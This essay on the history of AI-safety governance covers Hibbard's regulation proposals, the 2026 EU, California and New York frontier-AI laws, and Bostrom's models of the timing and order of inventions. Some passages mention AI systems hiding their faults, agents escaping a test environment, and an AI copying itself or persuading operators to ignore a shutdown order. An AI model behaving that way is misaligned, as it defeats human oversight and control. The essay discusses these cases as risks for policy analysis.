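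Like Joy, Hibbard argued by elimination. He thought prohibiting AI was technically impossible and politically unlikely, and leaving it unregulated was politically impossible and almost certainly unsafe, which left regulation. He answered the worry that rules would slow down only careful developers by arguing that outlaw projects would have to hide their computers and staff, while the government could give a safe project more money than any outlaw could find. He admitted that countries without such rules were "a disturbing problem", and hoped the world would be more democratic and cooperative by the time it mattered.

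### One specific regulation

On 26 May Yudkowsky challenged supporters of AI regulation to name one specific rule, detailed enough to enforce, that would make a safe Singularity more likely if the government tried to enforce it. He said that every supporter so far had failed. The challenge was a fairer standard than the guarantee he had demanded in 2001.

Hibbard replied three days later that any machine that learns and can do at least 10¹⁵ operations a second would have to start with "human happiness" as its only value. Human experts would train a program to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and the AI would try to produce what the program recognised.

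He described two ways to enforce the rule. Under the strict version, only a government project could build such machines, except for exempted harmless uses. Powerful chips would contain a device that stopped them from working together in large clusters without an inspection certificate, and the most powerful would go only to inspected computer centres. Treaties would set up international inspectors like those for atomic energy. Under the looser version, private projects could get a licence if they accepted inspectors on their design teams and convinced those inspectors that the design was safe.

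Hibbard conceded that no plan could "meet every contingency". Someone might build a human-level AI on a much smaller computer, or Saddam Hussein might buy a million PlayStation 2s and hire design geniuses to work in Kazakhstan. He thought governments would have to adapt as they went along.

In a passage that Hibbard quotes, Yudkowsky objected that an AI could satisfy the happiness rule with a bliss drug, or with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" that looked happy. The AI would seem to behave well until it was strong enough to replace people. Hibbard answered that an intelligent machine would come to understand that human happiness involves family, freedom, friends and useful work. He wrote that he loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice but had never considered drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recorder.

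The example doesn't help Hibbard much, because he presumably cares about more than how his wife sounds, whereas his rule would give the AI only one initial value. Years later, Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* repeated the objection with molecular smiley faces, and quoted Hibbard's reply that a recogniser better than any human would not be fooled by them. But a recogniser can classify every human face correctly and still misclassify objects it has never seen, and a superintelligence would have a strong reason to create such objects. Even a perfect recogniser might classify the drug's effects as happiness, since the people taking it would look and sound happy.

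Yudkowsky was therefore right about the rule's content, but Hibbard's ideas about enforcement don't depend on that content and have held up much better. Limits on computing power, controls on chips and inspected data centres are also the main elements of MIRI's draft treaty of 2025. Hibbard's figure of 10¹⁵ operations a second has held up less well, because one H100 chip can do roughly that. Nobody in 2026 can show what goals a large model has, so even under the looser version of the rule, an inspector who insisted on proof would never issue a licence.

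The bad rule made Yudkowsky distrust legislatures more. "There is no divine right of democracy; it does not confer infallibility," he wrote, adding that Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. Hibbard replied that everyone would have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or the Singularity Institute. Both voters and programmers can be wrong about engineering, and Yudkowsky had already changed his mind about several of his own designs.

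Hibbard raised a harder problem in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2006). He asked whether Yudkowsky's institute, if it wanted everyone to use a Friendly design but rejected government enforcement, planned to finish first and take over the world before governments could react. If not, he asked, who would enforce the design? Selective support provides no way to deal with a developer who isn't persuaded. In 2010 the institute still thought that the benefits of AI and the competition for it would make a restrictive global treaty hard to enforce (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). It came to support such a treaty much later.

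### What the laws of 2026 require

The European Union, California and New York have since passed laws on the most advanced AI models, and these laws partly test both men's predictions.

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, since August 2025. Developers must keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. The Act adds duties for models that pose a "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), developers of these models must test them for weaknesses and misuse, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattacks. Releasing the weights openly does not exempt a developer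 from these duties.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on these models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the European market, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Three weeks after enforcement began, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission was still reviewing the answers in October. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation* notes.

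California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Leading developers must publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The industry lobbied against stronger provisions, and legislators weakened the bill before passing it, as Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*.

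New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. These developers must register with a new state office, publish a safety framework, and report critical incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if lives are in immediate danger. Every three months, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries could be valuable because an AI that helps to build its successor does so inside the company. The office has opened its registration portal, and the state's attorney general announced an enforcement unit in November.

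Governor Kathy Hochul had New York's RAISE Act rewritten after signing it in December 2025 because she thought it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the rewrite also cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their original size, so a first violation can now cost a developer at most $1 million and a later one at most $3 million. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in more than $500 million. Fines that small are unlikely to change the plans of a company that expects a new model to earn billions.

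### Whether any law limits capability

None of these laws limits how capable a model may become. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could do 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days. Its owner would then have to publish documents and report incidents, but could continue training. MIRI's draft treaty, by contrast, would forbid new training runs above 10²⁴ operations.

The version of the RAISE Act that Hochul signed in December 2025 came somewhat closer because it barred large developers from deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. National Law Review's list of the final law's main requirements does not include this ban. Developers must instead publish and follow their own frameworks, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. The EU's power to restrict access to its market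 is stronger, but it would do little about a model that an American company kept for its own research.

Yudkowsky's prediction has failed, because legislators have not imposed Asimov's laws or any other theory of safe design. They have mostly told companies to write their own safety plans and carry them out, which makes the rules workable but leaves the hardest decisions to the developers. A company could comply with all three pieces of legislation and still build something it could not control. Hibbard got the agencies he called for and some of the political movement, but not the binding rule about what goals an AI may have, or any substitute for it.

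One bill in Congress goes further and would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) reports that Hochul is considering a similar power for New York. Such an order would depend on what a system could do, so it might work as a limit on capability. Yudkowsky distrusted this kind of restraint because it would fail against an AI that had copied itself elsewhere or could persuade its operators to ignore the order. It is still useful for systems that can do great damage but cannot resist being switched off.

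The state laws may not last in their present form. The Trump administration has spent a year trying to override state AI rules without a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A House bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, the main subjects of the California and New York laws. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, proposed in November to let states keep rules that protect people better than the federal ones.

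Some opponents of the AI companies have asked the courts for a limit that legislators have not enacted. On 12 November a coalition of online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). A judge who granted the request would have to decide which work counts as further development. Joy left that question open, and MIRI needed a full draft treaty to answer it.

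## Bostrom's proposal to change the order of inventions, 2001 to 2003

Like Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom doubted that bans would hold and wanted people to influence which technologies arrive first. He presented an early version of his case at a Foresight Institute gathering in Palo Alto in April 2001, and thanked Joy, Hanson and Gubrud, among others, for their help. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He thought it would be misguided to put the chance of such a disaster below 25 percent.

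If a stable world government stopped technological progress for good, Bostrom would count that as an existential disaster under the second half of the definition, even if everybody lived comfortably, because humanity would never become what it could have been. On this view, relinquishment can be good policy only if it is temporary. People who are content with human life roughly as it is have no reason to accept that part of the definition, and would find a permanent halt much less alarming.

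### Why trial and error fails

People usually learn to manage a danger by living through it, as they did with car crashes, reactor accidents and epidemics. Bostrom argued that this cannot work for existential disasters, because nobody could apply the lesson after the first one. People have to foresee the danger and accept the moral and economic burdens of preventing it.

People can still learn something about larger disasters from smaller ones. Bostrom granted this for asteroids, but thought most of the serious risks had no precedent. The philosopher Toby Ord is more hopeful about AI. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he thinks that if progress is gradual, people will eventually be able to see the danger from what existing systems can do, and that the United States and China could then agree not to build superintelligence. But such warnings help only if weaker systems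 fail in much the same way as stronger ones would, and an AI that can hide its faults might give no warning.

Bostrom's other general point was that reducing existential risk is a global public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they pay for it. Markets and governments therefore tend to provide too little of it. A country with 4 percent of the world's people, roughly the American share, gets about 4 percent of the lives saved. If it counts only its own citizens, it will reject any measure that costs it more than 4 percent of the measure's value to the world. Future generations would also benefit but can't contribute.

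### The policy list and pre-emptive force

*Existential Risks* proposes some uncontroversial policies. Bostrom wanted more research, complaining that scholars had written more about the dung fly than about human extinction. He wanted countries to share the cost of reducing the risks, and he wanted more money for tracking asteroids, preparing for epidemics and reviewing hazardous physics experiments. He also proposed a rule of thumb called "Maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning one without an existential disaster.

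Bostrom also wanted powerful countries to be ready to strike preemptively as a last resort. In his example, a leading laboratory has just built an assembler and others are close behind. Dangerous replicators are much easier to make than a defence against them, designs for them may already be on the Internet, and sooner or later somebody will release one. He hoped most countries would agree to limit the uses of assemblers for a time and accept thorough monitoring. Those that refused would face pressure, then threats, then attack. He regarded a decision to go ahead without adequate regulation as an act of aggression, more dangerous to the world than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions. He wanted the attackers to use no more force than necessary, and perhaps to compensate the attacked country's people.

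It would be hard to disagree with Bostrom if the facts were as he stipulated, but a real government would have only disputed forecasts and intelligence reports. A year after the paper appeared, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that inspectors never found. A government that had bombed a nanotechnology laboratory in 2010, when Yudkowsky expected assemblers, would have killed people to stop something that nobody can build yet. Readiness to strike first also gives other countries a reason to hide their work. MIRI's draft treaty, which keeps a similar last resort, tries to reduce this problem by specifying in advance what members are forbidden to do and how inspectors would check.

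### Slowing some technologies and speeding others

Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to stop people from developing a feasible technology with large commercial potential. An imperfect ban is good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, because each violation does only a little damage, but not for a replicator that can survive outdoors, because one violation could be fatal.

Bostrom believed that people have more influence over how fast technologies develop, and possibly over their order. He proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. He called this differential technological development. In biotechnology, for example, he wanted to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible. In nanotechnology, he wanted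 defences in place before many independent powers had the means to attack.

The proposal doesn't require slowing the dangerous work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weapon is eight years away and the defence against it ten. A programme that makes the defensive work 50 percent faster, but also makes the weapons work 10 percent faster, would bring the defence in 6.7 years and the weapon in 7.3. The weapon would arrive sooner than it would have without the programme, but the defence would already be in place.

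Bostrom was pessimistic only about bans on technologies that need no rare materials or large factories. The most advanced AI of 2026 needs both, so his argument against an AI ban is weaker now than it was in 2002. He also assumed that some governments would refuse to join a ban. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a contest between two states and finds that pausing becomes a state's best response, for purely selfish reasons, once the risk of catastrophe exceeds a threshold that depends on the gap between their capabilities.

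### Superintelligence before nanotechnology

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom applied the idea to superintelligence, which he wanted to come before nanotechnology. His reason was much the same as Yudkowsky's. Success with superintelligence would reduce the risks of nanotechnology far more than success with nanotechnology would reduce the risks of superintelligence. He argued that somebody will probably build superintelligence eventually if it is feasible, so humanity has to take that gamble whichever technology comes first. If superintelligence comes first, people may face only its risk, but if nanotechnology comes first, they have to survive both. He concluded that the total risk seems lowest if people build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

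Suppose superintelligence carries a 30 percent risk and nanotechnology a 10 percent risk. Humanity then has a 70 percent chance of surviving if superintelligence comes first. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and its overall chance is 63 percent (90 percent of 70 percent).

Bostrom also explained that if dangerous replicators were going to appear anyway, superintelligence could help by speeding up nanotechnology as a whole, which would shorten the period between the first replicators and an adequate shield. If each year of that period carried a 5 percent chance of disaster, the total risk would be about 40 percent over ten years but only 2.5 percent over six months.

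The comparison between 70 and 63 percent assumes that superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If hurrying to build it first raised its risk from 30 to 40 percent, the chance of survival would be 60 percent, and developing nanotechnology first would be slightly better, at 63 percent. "With great care" and "as soon as possible" are in tension, and Bostrom didn't say how much care he would give up for speed. Neither did Yudkowsky in his case for a nanotechnology deadline. Bostrom allowed one exception to his preferred order. Nanotechnology would make uploading much easier, so if uploading is the safer way to reach superintelligence, it might be better to have nanotechnology first.

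AI has since come first anyway, as Bostrom wanted, but the absence of assemblers also removes his main reason for hurry.

### The cost of each second of delay

If superintelligence leads to a vast and happy civilisation, waiting for it has a cost even if nothing goes wrong in the meantime. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, tried to estimate that cost. He started with the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and took roughly these figures:

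- The supercluster has about 10¹³ stars.
- With advanced nanotechnology, each star could power about 10⁴² computer operations per second.
- Simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations per second.

Multiplying the first two figures and dividing by the third gives 10³⁸ minds running at once. Each century of delay in colonising the supercluster therefore loses about 10³⁸ possible human lives, or about 10²⁹ every second. For readers who doubt that a simulation can be a person, Bostrom made a second estimate with ten billion biological humans around each star, which still gives a loss of more than ten trillion lives per second.

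Bostrom concluded from these numbers that whether colonisation happens at all matters far more than how soon it happens, even though they seem to be a reason for the fastest possible progress. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays people can affect last for years or decades. He calculated that, for a utilitarian who wants as much well-being as possible, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

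If the future lasts a billion years and each year is equally valuable, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth 1 percent of a billion years, or ten million years. A ten-year delay uses up only a hundred-millionth of that future, so it is worthwhile if it raises the chance of survival by a millionth of a percentage point.

On this argument, almost nothing matters except the effect on risk, so it favors delay only if delay lowers the risk. A delay that lowered the chance of survival by even a millionth of a point would be a mistake. The argument leaves open which effect a delay would have, but in *Ethical Issues*, published the same year, Bostrom thought that building superintelligence soon would lower the risk.

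The argument also depends on whose lives count. *The standard case for delaying AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a utilitarian case for delay needs a further claim, such as that the AIs people build won't be conscious in a way that matters morally. Without such a claim, a galaxy full of contented machines might be as valuable as one full of people, even if the machines had killed the people to take it over. This is a fair objection to a strict utilitarian, but most people would consider the killing very bad in itself, and a machine that only made paperclips might well leave nothing of value behind. A related essay, *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, objects to treating AI as so special that the tools for judging other policies no longer apply.

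### Counting only people now alive

Bostrom recognised that many people don't think they have a duty to create more happy lives. On a person-affecting view, extinction is bad because of what it does to people who exist. In 2003 he estimated that about six billion people would each lose an average of 40 years of life if humanity went extinct. He called that a large disaster, but on roughly the same scale as poverty and disease.

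The calculation changes if some people now alive could survive to benefit from a successful Singularity, perhaps for an enormously long time. Bostrom thought it unreasonable to put the chance of this below about 1 percent. Anyone who cares about existing people then has to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the certainty that people will die of old age during the delay. This gives some support to More's objection that relinquishment would abandon the sick and the old. *Existential Risks* had suggested that a smooth transition eighty years later might count as an existential disaster for the people alive in 2002, since almost all of them would be dead.

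Bostrom (2026) worked out this view in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, twenty-three years after *Astronomical Waste*. He compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejected the usual comparison with Russian roulette, in which a person who refuses to play is safe.

His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. Without it, people live another 40 years on average. With it, medicine keeps everybody as healthy as a 20-year-old. The yearly risk of death at that age is about 0.07 percent, which implies a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Launching then increases average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent, because 3 percent of 1,400 years is about 40 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would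 fall to 33 percent.

The next model asks when to launch. Let *P* be the chance that a launch kills everyone, and let safety research reduce *P* at a steady rate *k*. People die at a rate *m*₀ of 2.5 percent a year before a successful launch, and at a rate *m*₁ of about 0.07 percent afterwards. Waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as

*kP* > *m*₀(1 − *P*) − *m*₁.

The left side is the reduction in AI risk from waiting. The right side is roughly the share of people who die during the wait but would have been saved by a launch. If safety research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, the two sides are equal when *P* is 18.6 percent. Starting from 50 percent, the risk takes 9.4 years to fall to that level. The table gives some of the waiting times Bostrom calculated.

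| Yearly cut in AI risk | Initial risk 5 percent | 20 percent | 50 percent | 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| **1 percent** | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| **10 percent** | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| **50 percent** | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| **90 percent** | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

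Waits are short when research is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, and when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. If research makes no progress, launching is the better choice in the model even at a risk of 95 percent, since a 5 percent chance of 1,400 years averages 70 years.

Few people would accept that bet, so Bostrom tried less extreme assumptions. In one version, people value distant years less, value each extra year less the more years they already have, and enjoy life twice as much after a successful launch. If safety does not improve, the best choice under these assumptions is never to launch when the risk is 80 percent or more, but still to launch immediately when it is 50 percent.

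### Hurrying first and pausing later

Bostrom also thought safety research would go faster once researchers had the actual system to study. In one scenario the system already exists, and research reduces the risk at an annual rate of 70 percent for about four months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for five years and 2 percent after that. The best pause before launch is 1.3 years if the initial risk is 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years if it is 80 percent. In another scenario the system is ten years away. If developers could build it immediately, the best plan at an initial risk of 20 or 50 percent would be to do so and study it for 1.3 years before launch. Bostrom used the phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth" for this advice to build the system quickly and then pause before launching it.

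This advice assumes that a superintelligence is harmless until its makers decide to launch it. Bostrom mentioned that there may be no single moment of launch, but thought the main considerations would still apply. They apply poorly if the system can act on its own during the pause. Developers would keep a superintelligence in a test environment while they studied it, and OpenAI's agents got out of one. If much of the danger begins when the system first runs, pausing before then is safer, even though researchers then learn more slowly.

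Bostrom listed many ways in which a pause could backfire. It might exempt the military, drive the work into less careful countries, or become permanent. Hardware might keep improving during the pause, making progress more explosive once the pause ended. He found it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its lead on extra precautions, because such a pause needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up.

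How long to wait depends heavily on the moral view. For someone who counts all future generations, the main danger in waiting is the chance of some other existential disaster, and ordinary deaths matter very little by comparison. Suppose this chance is 0.1 percent a year, the risk from AI starts at 50 percent, and research cuts that risk by 10 percent a year. Replacing 2.5 percent with 0.1 percent in Bostrom's rule, and leaving out ordinary mortality, gives a wait of about 38 years, until the risk from AI is below 1 percent, compared with 9.4 years when only people now alive count. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, had already found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more.

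The 2026 paper dismayed the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objected that the paper leaves out future generations, whose interests Bostrom had done so much to make people consider, and that most people would reject the gambles it recommends. He thought nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and was shocked that Bostrom didn't discuss consent. In the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom replied to a similar criticism that he was examining one moral view at a time, and that the view in this paper wasn't the one he would endorse all things considered.

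His answer addresses the charge that he had abandoned future generations, but not the one about consent. Averages also hide conflicts between people's interests. Bostrom noted that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. A vote would at least let people weigh these interests themselves, but those who lost would still be bound by the result, and some could die because of it.

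### Whether people can change the order

Differential technological development requires somebody to know which technologies are protective. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) recalls Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The bomb's designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, and the fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. Predicting how whole fields of technology will interact over decades is much harder than what these experts were trying to do, which was to predict the behaviour of a device they had built themselves.

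Bostrom ranked the misuse of nanotechnology as the most likely cause of sudden extinction. He put badly programmed superintelligence only fourth, after nuclear war and the possibility that humanity lives in a computer simulation that somebody switches off. So far this ranking has held up no better than Yudkowsky's nanotechnology deadline. Bostrom offered it tentatively, as a basis for discussion, but a policy of changing the order of inventions has to rely on some such ranking.

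The same research can also serve both attack and defence. Bostrom described how Australian scientists trying to develop a contraceptive to control mice accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. They published the result. Similarly, in 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour, partly to make it safer. OpenAI later used the method to make ChatGPT pleasant and useful, and ChatGPT drew a great deal of money into building more powerful models.

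Bostrom replied to this kind of objection in a footnote, writing that "unmixed blessings are hard to come by". He still thought surveillance and intelligence enhancement were worth promoting on balance, though he wanted the public to be able to monitor the surveillance agencies. This is reasonable, since a technology with mixed effects can still improve the order of inventions, as in the example of the weapon and the defence, but only if it helps the protective side considerably more. He also recommended promoting information technology because it makes people smarter collectively. It probably has done so, but as Yudkowsky had warned, faster computers have helped people to build AI much more than to control it.

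*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) estimates how much a developer could reduce the risk of catastrophe by shifting computing power to safety research. It starts from a 75 percent chance of catastrophe and assumes that a 12-month pause would reduce this to 40 percent. Devoting 11.5 percent of computing power to safety, taken from the share that serves customers, lowers the risk to between 43 and 58 percent, depending on how much a pause is assumed to help. Taking the computing power from other AI research instead cuts 22 to 28 percent more of the hazard for each unit moved. This fits Bostrom's proposal well, because such a transfer slows dangerous work as well as speeding up protective work. But the starting risk and the benefit of a pause are guesses, so the comparison between the two sources of computing power is more informative than the risk figures.

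*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) argues that another month of delay is worthwhile when the safety knowledge gained, multiplied by all the danger still ahead, exceeds the danger of waiting that month. Knowledge also makes the waiting itself safer. If it reduces the hazard at a rate of 10 percent a month, a 12-month pause adds only as much exposure as seven months at the initial level. The rule assumes that development later resumes along the same path. Growing computing power prevents this, because a laboratory that waits has more of it when it restarts.

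The same growth limits how long rivals can sustain a joint pause. In the baseline of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the developer in second place needs 12 months to catch up with the leader when a pause begins, but less than six after two years of compliance. A proposed 36-month pause is sustainable only if the parties review it by about month 19. If they do matching amounts of safety research during the pause, the review can wait until about month 25.
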